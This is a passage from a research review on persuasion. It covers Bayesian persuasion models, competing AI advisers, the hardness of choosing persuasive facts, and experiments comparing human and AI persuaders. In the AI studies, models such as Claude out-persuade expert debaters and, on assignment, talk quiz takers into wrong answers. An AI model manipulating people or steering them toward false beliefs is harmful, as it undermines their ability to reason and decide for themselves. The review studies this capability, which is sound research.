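The example also assumes that the prosecutor must report whatever he finds. This is roughly true in American criminal courts, where Brady v. Maryland (1963) requires prosecutors to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. Medical researchers face a similar constraint when journals require them to register a trial before it begins. Many other persuaders can hide an unwelcome result, but this does not help them against a rational listener, who believes less of what she hears when she knows that the sender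 may hide things. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender gains at least as much in their model as in any other form of communication between the same two parties. The 60% is therefore the most the prosecutor can achieve with a rational judge. A real judge might forget how few defendants were guilty to begin with, or take a positive result at face value, and then the prosecutor could do better.

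### Competition between persuaders

The prosecutor can easily lose this advantage if the defence can order a test too. The judge convicts the 60 people with positive results, exactly half of whom are guilty. If a defence test conclusively identifies just one of the guilty people, 29 of the other 59 are guilty. That is slightly under half, so the judge acquits all 59, and the prosecutor needs a more informative test to get any of them convicted.

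*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a result by Ravindran and Cui on persuaders with directly opposed aims. The listener learns the whole truth in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which neither side could gain by changing only its own choice. But the proof works only if the listener has a different best action for each possible state of the world. A judge choosing between two verdicts, for guilt and innocence, can meet this requirement, but a voter choosing between two parties in any of a hundred possible economic situations cannot.

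Collina and colleagues consider a user with several AI advisers, none of which fully shares her aims. Suppose a doctor consults systems sponsored by rival drug companies. Each system favours good treatment but also favours its sponsor's drug. If every relevant company has a system on the market, averaging the systems' aims cancels out the preferences for particular drugs and leaves the doctor's own aim. Collina and colleagues prove that when the user's aims lie close to some weighted mixture of the advisers' aims, competition can serve her about as well as one perfectly aligned adviser. The basic version of the proof assumes that she knows how each system will behave and makes the best possible use of it, and that a perfectly aligned adviser could lead her to the best decision. In another version, she tests all the systems and then uses only the best one. This version needs no further assumptions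 about the information each side holds.

The mixture condition fails if all the advisers lean the same way. Drug companies compete over which pill a doctor prescribes, but they would all rather she prescribed a pill than exercise, and no mixture of their aims removes that preference. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about a listener who picks one of several senders. If the senders' interests differ even slightly, they compete for her by offering more and more information, until she has everything relevant to her decision. But senders whose interests coincide perfectly can keep the advantage a single sender would have.

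*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) finds that this pressure also applies to a persuader who talks to each listener in private, if rivals can offer the same listener a personalised service. Each then has to reveal everything to win her. Real people compete less fiercely than the persuaders in these models. In a laboratory experiment, *Competition in Persuasion* (2021), adding a second sender gave listeners more information and higher payoffs, but the senders still held some information back.

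### The cost of finding a persuasive argument

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor finds his best strategy without effort, but lawyers and campaign staff spend much of their working lives looking for arguments. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (Wojtowicz, 2024) treats this work as a search problem. A persuader has a collection of facts and wants to raise a listener's belief in a claim above a threshold. The listener updates correctly on the facts she hears but, unlike Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge, makes no allowance for how the persuader selected them. The problem is to decide whether any selection of the facts would raise her belief above the threshold.

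A persuader choosing which of 30 facts to present has 2³⁰ possible selections, or about a billion. The persuader cannot assess the facts one by one, because each may change the significance of the others. A suspect's presence near a burglary looks bad until the jury hears that he lives across the street. It looks bad again if they hear that he told the police he was abroad.

Wojtowicz argued that the problem of selecting facts to persuade a listener is NP-complete. This means that anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but a method that quickly found one in every case would also quickly solve a large family of other difficult problems. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Grastien (2025), in *Complexity Results of Persuasion*, found that Wojtowicz's proof was wrong because it relied on a case that is easy to solve, in which the listener has to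 become certain. A true fact can only rule possibilities out, so if all the facts together do not establish the claim, no selection from them will, and the persuader need only check the complete set. When the listener can be persuaded without becoming certain, leaving out a fact that counts against the claim can help. Grastien supplied a new proof that finding a selection is hard for this more general problem.

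Both proofs concern the worst case, and cherry-picking is often easy. For example, a persuader who wants an average to look high can report only the highest measurements. Even so, Wojtowicz thinks the difference in difficulty between finding an argument and checking it helps explain why people accept arguments from others even when all the information is public. It would also explain why law, advertising and politics have needed so much skilled labour. But the quick check shows only that the facts the listener has heard support the claim. She would have to find the missing facts to learn whether they undermine it.

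The hard cases remain hard for AI systems because each additional fact doubles the number of possible selections. A computer a thousand times faster could search exhaustively through only about ten more facts. In practice, persuaders only need an argument that is good enough, and a system that drafts and compares hundreds of them in a few minutes can replace a good deal of skilled labour. Listeners can use the same systems. The tenant could ask one for the strongest case against the rent increase, if she has the time and knows she needs it. As arguments take less labour to produce, getting people to listen becomes a larger part of the cost of persuasion, which is the problem Chen and colleagues met on Meta.

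Cheaper persuasion might also change what those in power want from it. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a ruling elite that needs majority support for each policy but does not know which policy it will want next. If 90% of the public favours one option, switching to the other means converting 40% of the population, whereas an evenly split public requires converting very few people. In the model, an elite that shifts opinion at all therefore shifts it towards an even split, and cheaper persuasion brings society there faster. When two rival elites take turns in power, an evenly split public is also easy for the opponent to win over. Each elite then has a reason to push opinion so far to one side that the other cannot afford to reverse it, and cheaper persuasion may either increase or reduce division. The model assumes that an elite can achieve any change in opinion if it spends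 enough, but the small effects of real campaigns give some reason to doubt this.

### When an unequal relation is objectionable

A patient goes to a doctor because she knows more about medicine than he does, so he usually cannot check her diagnosis. Her knowledge serves him as long as she wants him to recover, and he can ask for a second opinion if he doubts her. If a drug company starts paying her for each prescription, she becomes no more knowledgeable or persuasive, but he now has good reason to object. A chatbot that gives medical advice can have the same advantage in knowledge, but its user may not know who its principal is, meaning the person or organisation it works for.

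Young children have even fewer defences. They cannot check most of what a teacher tells them, they struggle to argue back, and the law makes them attend school. People accept this inequality partly because the teacher's job is to reduce it. A child who learns arithmetic can eventually catch the teacher's mistakes. But good intentions do not justify every use of an advantage over someone who cannot easily argue back or leave. Parents would be much less happy with a teacher who used the same authority to win children over to a political party, even if she sincerely thought it was for their good.

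A juror trying to reach the right verdict has to listen to an advocate who is trying to win and has no duty to share the juror's aim. Courts allow this because an opposing advocate will answer, a judge enforces the rules of evidence, and the prosecution must disclose evidence that helps the defence. These protections are much weaker if one side has a team of specialists and the other has a tired lawyer who met his client that morning. The juror may never notice this imbalance, even though it can send the defendant to prison.

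The size of the gap therefore seems to matter less than what happens when the persuader is mistaken or self-interested. An unequal relation is easier to defend if the listener, or someone acting for them, can discover the problem in time to act on it. Such safeguards do not excuse manipulation. Gorin's doctor, who quoted the death rate to discourage a patient from seeking a scarce treatment, wronged her even if his hospital reviews such decisions carefully.

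### Epistemic injustice and epistemic inequality

Two people with the same evidence and skill may still differ in how readily others believe them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term epistemic injustice for wronging someone in their capacity as a knower. A jury that doubts a truthful witness because of her accent gives her too little credibility. It may also give too much to a man whose voice and profession it associates with authority. This excess can harm others, because when two witnesses contradict each other, a jury that believes one too readily will believe the other too little. The same could happen to a patient if clinic staff trusted a fluent diagnostic system over her account of her pain.

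Unfair distrust makes a person less persuasive, and excess credibility makes them more so. But persuasive power can be unequal without either. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge gives the prosecutor exactly as much credence as his test deserves, yet the prosecutor still gets twice as many convictions as he would if the judge knew who was guilty.

Shoshana Zuboff's term epistemic inequality means unequal access to learning, and especially the gap between what people can know and what companies can know about them. She blames businesses that collect data on people's behaviour, use it to predict what they will do and sell the predictions. One of her examples is Mario Costeja González, a Spanish lawyer. Google searches for his name kept bringing up the foreclosure of his home long after he had resolved the matter, and in 2014 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled in his favour.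 Google's Eric Schmidt described the case as a collision between a right to be forgotten and a right to know. For Zuboff, the court was deciding who has the right to know about a person's past.

Zuboff's concern is closest to one component of persuasive capacity, knowledge of the listener. A lender that can tell when a customer is short of money has an advantage over that customer, but it gains persuasive power only if the information helps it change her mind. Zuboff also asks who decides who knows, which applies directly to the courtroom, where the prosecutor decides what the judge can learn. The judge already reasons perfectly, so training in logic or statistics would not help her, but a right to order her own tests would free her from depending on the prosecutor's choice.

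## How much people differ in persuasive skill

Skill at argument is the part of persuasive capacity that people notice most easily, but a persuader's record also depends on who the listeners are and what position he has to defend. A canvasser in a friendly neighborhood will win more support than an equally skilled one in a less friendly neighborhood. Researchers can separate skill from these circumstances by assigning persuaders to listeners at random and giving everyone the same position to defend.

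### Canvassers in a referendum

*The Elements of Political Persuasion* (Dewan, Humphreys and Rubenson, 2014) describes a field experiment conducted before a 2009 referendum in British Columbia on replacing first-past-the-post elections with the single transferable vote, a more proportional system. The researchers randomly assigned the reform campaign's canvassers, who were aged 19 to 63 and supported several parties, to neighbourhoods around Vancouver. At some doors the canvassers only announced the date of the referendum. At others they added a scripted argument for reform, a flyer with a public figure's endorsement, or both. Interviewers who did not know what each household had heard visited the households two to four days later.

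The campaign raised the share of people intending to vote Yes by about 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 18), but which canvasser called made little difference. The canvasser's identity explained 3% of the variation in Yes intentions between locations, or 5% among households that heard an argument, and chance could easily have produced either figure.

However, only 478 people answered the question about voting, so the study could have missed large differences between canvassers. The researchers simulated a campaign in which half the canvassers were effective and half were not. Even with a gap of 25 percentage points between the two halves, more than twice the effect of the whole campaign, a result as weak as theirs appeared about half the time. The experiment therefore rules out only very large differences in ability.

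The script also kept persuaders from choosing their own arguments, as they normally would. In an earlier experiment in São Tomé and Príncipe, Humphreys and two other researchers randomly assigned leaders to public discussions of national policy. The leader's characteristics often predicted up to half of the variation in what the groups decided. Those leaders could make whatever arguments they liked, and they may have wanted different policies. Dewan and colleagues therefore see two possible explanations for their own result. Personal qualities may matter little once the message is fixed, or good persuaders may succeed by choosing the right thing to say.

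### A tournament for persuaders

In a much larger test, the persuaders chose their own words. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes this test, a tournament used to select the expert persuaders for the study in the opening section. Forecasting tournaments had identified "superforecasters", people who consistently predict world events better than their peers, and the researchers wanted to know whether persuasion has an equivalent. They recruited 1,154 people in Britain through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Over three weeks and four rounds, the recruits held 9,475 text conversations with 2,634 other participants, and the most persuasive in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiments, and 87 took part.

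The table compares the shifts that these selected laypeople and the other human persuaders produced, relative to the control group.

| Persuaders | Number | Shift in points (95% interval) | Hourly pay and preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 (3.3 to 6.1) | £12, no preparation |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 (5.8 to 8.7) | £24, four days' notice, three hours of tournament conversations |
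| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 (5.4 to 8.5) | £140, a week's notice |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 (6.8 to 9.7) | £30, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | 9.7 (7.7 to 11.8) | £30, about 16 hours of paid research in total, eight hours of coaching |

All five groups changed people's minds, but none did so as much as the AI systems. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. They also chose the issues that everyone argued about. Even so, they moved opinions only 3.6 points further than did people who had signed up for an online task and weren't told the topic in advance. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, yet they did about as well as the selected laypeople. They may have been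 at a disadvantage because they had to type and could not use their voice or appearance.

Coaching had little detectable effect. The returning debaters practised against the AI system that had beaten them and reread their old conversations, which were marked with how much each listener's opinion had shifted. They improved by an estimated 1.0 point (interval −0.5 to 2.5).

Individuals within a group seem to have differed even less than the groups did. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled the groups and estimated a standard deviation between persuaders of about 0.7 points, so about two-thirds of persuaders would fall within 0.7 points of their group's average. If that figure also holds for the original recruits, even perfectly selecting the best tenth would have raised the average by only about 1.2 points. The selected laypeople beat the random ones by 2.5 points, and the rest of that advantage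 probably came from practice, advance notice and the chance to win up to £1,000.

The spread may be wider in some groups. The researchers estimated a 0.09% chance that a new selected layperson would exceed the AI systems' average of 13.9 points. If selected laypeople's skill follows a bell curve, that implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Someone two standard deviations above the group's average of 7 points would then move listeners by about 11 points, a large enough difference for a campaign to want to pay for.

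### Luck in rankings of persuaders

A campaign that ranked its persuaders by their results would see much larger differences than these. Suppose 100 equally skilled persuaders hold ten conversations each. Listeners vary for reasons unrelated to the persuader, and in the opening section's example their final ratings had an unexplained spread of 15 points. The average of ten conversations then has a standard error of 15/√10, or about 4.7 points. The top persuader will typically score about 12 points above the average by luck alone, and the bottom one about 12 points below.

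If true skill also varies, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, its share of the variance in the ranking is

0.7² / (0.7² + 4.7²) ≈ 0.02

Only 2% of the variance in persuaders' scores comes from skill, so the best estimate for someone who scored 10 points above average is that she is 0.2 points better than average. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. If the true standard deviation of skill is 2 points, skill's share of the variance rises to about 15% and the estimate to 1.5 points. With the smaller spread of skill in the 2% case, each persuader would need about 460 conversations before skill contributed as much to the ranking as luck.

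After a similar adjustment, the highest of 318 individual estimates in the human groups was 9.9 points. It belonged to a coached debater and was almost the same as that group's average. Luck also affects selection by tournament, since some people advance because they met agreeable listeners, but requiring success over several rounds reduces its effect. Measuring the winners again in a new experiment prevents their earlier luck from inflating the result. These methods don't rule out the existence of extraordinary persuaders, because a sample of a few hundred people would probably not include anyone with a gift that only one person in 10,000 had.

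People are also poor judges of their own influence. *Politically knowledgeable ideologues believe they are less effective in political conversations* (Combs, 2026) reanalysed two experiments in which Americans discussed politics with anonymous partners through a messaging app. In one, Democrats and Republicans tried to persuade each other about immigration or gun control. In the other, pairs of Democrats tried to agree on the best candidate to beat Donald Trump. Combs measured in four ways whether each participant had changed their partner's opinion. Participants who had done so felt significantly more influential than those who hadn't on only one of these measures, and the difference was slight. Participants who knew more about politics thought they had less influence, but their knowledge made no difference to their actual influence.

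Poor feedback may be one reason why experience helps so little. A chess player finds out who won, but someone who argues about immigration at dinner rarely learns whether anyone thought differently the next day. Fundraisers get better feedback because they can see who donates, but even they may not know which remark made the difference.

### Persuading people on the other side

Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive?* describes a 2025 study in which Martin Naunov and two colleagues looked for what the best persuaders have in common. They paid more than 400 people to write arguments about immigration, climate and transgender rights for readers who disagreed with them. More than 3,000 readers rated their own opinion from 0 to 10, read a randomly chosen argument against it, and then rated their opinion again. About 30% of the attempts moved the reader towards the writer's view, and about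 11% moved the reader away from it.

The researchers could not distinguish that 11% from measurement error. If error alone makes 11% of readers appear to shift in one direction, it presumably does the same to about as many in the other, so the arguments may have persuaded closer to one in five. That is still a substantial share for a single message on a divisive subject.

The most successful writers could see the issue from the reader's side, told personal stories and pointed out common ground. Those who stressed their own political knowledge did worst, and piling up facts to prove readers wrong did not work. These are correlations, so other differences between the writers, such as how clearly they wrote, may explain the results.

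In the expert-persuader study, by contrast, persuaders said they had relied mainly on stories, the listener's values or attentive questions, rather than on facts, in 71% of the human conversations. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the others, and persuaders who made more factual claims tended to do better. The two results may both be right, because readers of a single hostile message can't ask questions and may take a list of facts as an attack, while people in a conversation can ask for the facts that bear on their own doubts. Neither study randomly assigned people to use stories or facts, so the evidence for the advice to "tell a story" is weaker than its popularity suggests.

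### Shared race, gender and age

Campaigns often try to match canvassers with voters who resemble them. In *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) surveyed a small group of campaigners and academics, and 80% expected a canvasser to be more persuasive with voters of the same race. The researchers then combined eight American experiments, with 6,139 observations, in which conversation partners were paired largely by chance. Six tested doorstep conversations about transgender people, immigration or abortion, and two tested video calls between Democrats and Republicans.

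The doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.10 standard deviations on average. When the canvasser and voter shared a race, the estimated effect was 0.007 larger, with a standard error of 0.028, so the true increase is unlikely to exceed 0.06. Matching them by gender or age made no detectable difference either. Where records existed, voters were also no more likely to open the door to a canvasser who resembled them.

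Broockman and colleagues draw on theories that distinguish careful thinking from quick judgement. People who give a message little thought may rely on cues such as who is speaking, but having to respond in a conversation makes them attend to the argument. That explanation fits the results, but the experiments did not test it. The evidence is also thin in some cases where matching might matter most. Among voters of colour, the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a benefit from matching larger than the whole average effect. The experiments mostly concerned social issues, and the topic was often unrelated to the characteristic the two people shared.

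A speaker's apparent identity can still affect persuasion. In the experiment with pairs of Democrats, the app gave some participants an avatar whose gender did not match their own. Combs reports that men who appeared as women had less influence, but women who appeared as men did not have more. The men's loss of influence fits Fricker's account of listeners who give some speakers too little credibility, even if shared identity does not help a speaker persuade.

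### Manipulative people and controlling relationships

The persuaders in these experiments mostly argued for a public position in one short meeting with a stranger. People who manipulate others for gain often work in other ways. Psychologists call a cynical, calculating willingness to use other people Machiavellianism, and they group it with narcissism and psychopathy as the "dark triad". They measure it with questionnaires that ask questions such as whether it is wise to flatter important people. In a game that Richard Christie and Florence Geis described in 1970, any two of three players could share ten dollars by agreeing to leave out the third. High scorers took much more of the money than low scorers. Across Christie and Geis's experiments, high scorers tended to do best when they met others face to face and had room to improvise. A scripted doorstep visit leaves little room to improvise.

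Such a questionnaire measures willingness to manipulate, and willing people may not be good at it. A high scorer may just use methods that others refuse to use, such as lying or playing two friends against each other. These methods give the high scorer more options than an honest person of equal talent, but this advantage would not show up when both have to argue about a tax.

Fraud also depends on choosing the victim. The computer scientist Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that emails offering a share of a Nigerian fortune are absurd because each reply takes up the fraudster's time, and an absurd story puts off everyone except the people most likely to pay. Suppose the message reaches a million people and ten of them lose their savings. Researchers who sent it to a random sample would measure an average effect of a thousandth of a percentage point, and would probably conclude that it did not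 work. Random assignment removes the selection of listeners that the fraudster relies on.

In an abusive relationship, the persuader can also change the listener's circumstances. The sociologist Evan Stark popularised the term coercive control for a pattern in which one partner isolates the other, monitors her, controls her money and punishes disobedience. Much of this is coercion, but it also changes what she believes. When he tells her she has misremembered an argument, no friend is there to contradict him. He needs little skill because he has left her no way to check what he says and made it hard for her to leave.

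Cults combine selection with isolation. Eileen Barker, a sociologist who studied the Unification Church in Britain around 1980, found that about nine in ten people who attended its residential workshops did not join, and most who joined left within a few years. That is a modest success rate for a movement often accused of brainwashing. For the few who stayed, though, membership could determine where they lived and whom they married. Looking only at the most famous cult leaders, like looking only at the top of a ranking, also exaggerates the effect of charisma, because few people write books about equally charismatic preachers who attracted a dozen followers.

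Political experiments cannot show how much power some people have over those who depend on them, because no researcher could ethically assign volunteers to an abusive partner or a closed sect. Evidence of this power comes mostly from victims, court cases and former members, and it rarely includes the people on whom the same tactics failed. Even for ordinary persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues caution that friends or doctors may have more influence than strangers, and that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they tested.

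### Differences in susceptibility

If fraudsters succeed by finding the right listener, some people must be easier to persuade than others. Questionnaires predict these differences only weakly. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports three experiments with AI persuaders in which participants completed the Susceptibility to Persuasion scale. Within each experiment, scores were only weakly and inconsistently related to who changed their minds. When the three experiments were combined, the persuader's success rate was 3.9 percentage points higher with participants who scored one standard deviation higher.

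Most of this link came from need for cognition, a disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. People with more of it were harder to persuade. The scale has ten parts, so at least one was likely to look important by chance. After a correction for this, need for cognition still predicted how much participants' confidence changed, but its link to the persuader's success narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Resistance also doesn't necessarily show good judgement, since a person who rejects true and false claims alike is hard to persuade but no better informed.

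Someone may also be easy to influence without being easy to win over. Among less educated voters in British Columbia, the reform campaign mainly led people with no opinion to form one, and some of them formed an opinion against the reform. The subgroup was small, so the evidence is only suggestive, but a campaign that targets undecided voters could turn some of them against its cause.

A score from a single day also doesn't reflect changes in a person's circumstances. Someone who would normally delete an investment offer may read it carefully after losing a job, and a widower with nobody to talk to in the evenings may keep answering a stranger's messages. Both are as intelligent as before, but they have more reason to hope the message is genuine and perhaps fewer people around them to tell them it isn't.

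## AI systems compared with human persuaders

In early experiments, language models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies (17,422 participants) that directly compared a model with human persuaders. Across 12 estimates, the models' average advantage was 0.02 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so any overall difference was very small.

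However, the search for studies ended in May 2025, and many of the results it found were already dated. Five of the 12 estimates came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, early OpenAI models, and seven measured the effect of a single written message. The results also varied far more than chance would explain. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the model, format and subject together, models did better relative to people in conversations than in single messages, by about half a standard deviation. But that analysis estimated six quantities from only 12 results. It also ranked GPT-3 above its successor, GPT-4, which suggests that it was partly fitting noise.

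### The first signs of an advantage

In two of the seven studies, the model was more persuasive than people in live conversations, at least under some conditions. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant, and the researchers measured how far people moved towards their opponent's side. In half the debates of each kind, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

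Without the data, GPT-4 and the human opponents were statistically indistinguishable in persuasiveness. With it, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with a human who had no data (interval 26% to 161%). This means that when the two differed in persuasiveness, GPT-4 was the more persuasive one in 64% of cases (1.81/2.81). People given the same data showed no benefit. GPT-4's instructions limited it to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and later experiments suggest that such a limit removes much of a model's advantage.

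In the second study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid human persuaders for success, because unpaid volunteers who make little effort are easy to outperform. Quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for correct ones. Meanwhile, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to talk them into an assigned answer, which was as likely to be wrong as right.

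Quiz takers chose the answer their persuader was assigned to argue for 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Claude and 59.9% when it was a human. Someone who ignored the persuader would have chosen that answer about half the time, so Claude changed roughly 17 answers in every hundred and human persuaders changed roughly 10. Claude's lead was 10.3 percentage points when persuaders argued for wrong answers and 3.5 points when they argued for right ones. The lead may have been smaller for right answers because most quiz takers would have answered correctly anyway, which left little room for improvement.

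Claude's lead also shrank during the quiz, starting at about 13 points and falling by about one point with each question, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. Quiz takers who stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Trust in human persuaders did not fall after the same experience. In a follow-up with a different model, DeepSeek v3, Liu and colleagues found no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment.

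Newer models also did better against campaign advertising. In the 2025 experiment on college tuition for undocumented immigrants, a chatbot and a video were about equally persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four newer models on the same question in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. The models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, while a video advocate raised it by 13.5. The video lasted no more than a minute and the conversations typically ran to seven turns, so the extra time may explain part of the difference. The comparison is still useful to a campaign choosing between the two methods, but testing whether a model argues better than a person would require both to hold the same kind of conversation.

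### The contest with expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* made that comparison with much stronger human persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 persuadees took part in 18,978 conversations. The three experiments on political opinions used the design described in the opening section, and their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade with facts and evidence. The researchers did not tell persuadees whether their partner was human, and the software blocked copying and pasting to stop human persuaders from pasting in AI-written text.

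The debaters and the selected laypeople could earn a bonus for each conversation as well as the prizes for the best persuaders. The bonus was £15 multiplied by the ratio of the persuader's effect to the AI's. Someone half as persuasive as the AI would earn £7.50 per conversation, and average bonuses ranged from about £8 to £10.

The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points on the 100-point scale. That was 8.2 points more than randomly recruited laypeople, 5.6 more than selected laypeople, 5.9 more than professional canvassers and 4.6 more than elite debaters. Each estimate has a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The AI systems' effect was about one and a half times that of the debaters and nearly three times that of the randomly recruited laypeople.

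Among people who had opposed the stance, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. The AI systems were more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Their lead was larger with people who started further from the AI's position, though people who already agree have less room to move. It was slightly larger with people who knew less about the issue.

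Uneven dropout could have distorted these results. About 5% of the persuadees who had been matched with a partner left before the final rating, and in the first two experiments fewer left after talking to an AI system than after talking to a human. The researchers calculated that the AI systems would still have had a lead even if the pattern of departures had favoured them as much as possible.

A group average could hide a few people who are as good as the AI, but the sample gives no sign of any. The highest of the 318 individual estimates, after the adjustment for luck, was 9.9 points, well below the AI average of 13.9. When the researchers repeated the analysis without that adjustment, three of the 318 came out significantly above the AI average. If everyone had been exactly as good as the AI, chance would have put about 16 there.

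The coaching also let the 43 returning debaters see what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, their messages were 19% longer, and they made 54% more factual claims per conversation. When the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI conversations in the same experiment, the AI's lead was 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it. (The figure of 4.6 comes from an analysis that pooled all three experiments on opinions.) Coaching clearly did not close the gap, and it may not have narrowed it, because the debaters' own improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

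### Donations to charity

Because people may agree with an argument without acting on it, the fourth experiment measured whether persuadees gave away money. The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Each persuadee talked to one of these canvassers, to Claude Opus 4.6 or to an AI system that chatted about a neutral subject. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity.

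Compared with the neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The difference was 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher after talking to Claude, and those who gave also gave more. Claude's effect was more than three times the canvassers', but this ratio is less certain than the 14.7 pence difference because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

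The canvassers' firm knew the charity well, but the canvassers again had to type instead of talking in person. Claude had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve, a method that had worked in an earlier experiment on political action. The stakes were also low, since giving up part of a £1 survey bonus is a much smaller decision than signing up for a monthly payment.

The researchers asked persuadees about seven possible reasons for giving, such as strong emotion, a concrete plan to give and a belief that the money would make a difference. Persuadees rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven, and found it more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Because Claude scored higher on everything, the ratings may reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they do not show which of the seven produced the donations.

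### Speed and length of replies

Debaters in the first experiment took about 95 seconds to write an average reply of 54 words. The AI systems wrote 294 words in less than a second. The researchers call the rate at which a persuader produces text "throughput". Over six replies, a debater wrote about 320 words and an AI system about 1,760. Persuadees spent much of a conversation with a debater waiting for replies. With an AI system they spent the time reading, since a typical adult needs more than a minute to read 294 words.

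To find out how much throughput mattered, they added a condition in which the AI systems had to write at human length and speed. Software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds. Length was harder to control, because models follow instructions about word counts only loosely. The researchers solved this by setting a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the average length the model should reach by the end of the experiment, M is its average so far, and p is the share of conversations already complete. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its new target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average down to 51. In the experiment, the slowed AI systems averaged 55 words per reply, close to the debaters' average.

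At that pace the AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6). The full-speed AI systems beat the slowed ones by 4.2 points (2.8 to 5.5). Because the researchers randomly assigned persuadees to the fast or slow version of the same models, this is good evidence that the limits on speed and length caused the drop.

The slowed AI still wrote more words in total than the coached debaters, because its conversations lasted 6.4 turns on average, against 4.7 for theirs. It tied with the debaters even though they had prepared at length and it had only its instructions. Throughput accounts for the AI's lead over this group, the best of the human groups, but the models also had to argue well enough to match the debaters when limited to short, slow messages.

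### Claim density

Longer replies could persuade by containing more facts, seeming more authoritative or tiring the reader. The researchers favour the first explanation. They used software to count the fact-checkable claims in each conversation (its claim density) and found that slowing the AI cut the average from about 37 to about 12.

Ratings from the people being persuaded fit this account. With the slowed AI, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by only six or seven points, and people found the slowed AI more human. If long replies had persuaded people mainly by building rapport, ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood should have fallen at least as much as ratings of argument strength and learning.

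Persuasion also rose with the number of claims across the 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the first two experiments. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in the groups' average effects (R² = 0.89). The relationship was roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of the number of claims went with about the same increase in persuasion. It also held among the human groups alone, and the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could detect no remaining difference in persuasion between AI systems and people.

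A correlation across 13 group averages does not prove that claims cause persuasion. Nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Slowing the AI reduced the number of claims, but it also shortened the explanations around them and made people wait. Groups that made more claims also differed in other ways. The debaters, for instance, knew the issues better than random laypeople and had more practice in argument. The R² of 0.89 applies to group averages, which remove most of the differences between individuals, so it does not measure how well the number of claims explains why one persuadee changed her mind and another did not.

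A rough calculation from the study's figures suggests that persuasion depends on more than the number of claims. When the AI went from 12 claims to 37, about 1.6 doublings, its effect rose by 4.2 points, or 2.6 points per doubling. Coaching raised the debaters' count by 1.6 claims, an increase of 54%, which implies that they then made about 4.6 claims per conversation. The slowed AI made 12, nearly 1.4 doublings more, so at that rate it should have beaten them by about 3.6 points. But the two tied, and the confidence interval excludes a lead that large. The debaters apparently persuaded more per claim, perhaps because they chose claims that answered what the persuadee had just said.

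If more claims do cause more persuasion, the researchers point out that there could be several reasons. Each claim might add a little weight, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. Listeners might also take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without considering most of them. The reason matters for the earlier question of whether forty claims in ten minutes amount to manipulation, because a listener who finds the one argument relevant to her has reasoned about it, unlike a listener impressed by the length of the list. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some people ten strong claims and others the same ten plus twenty weak ones.

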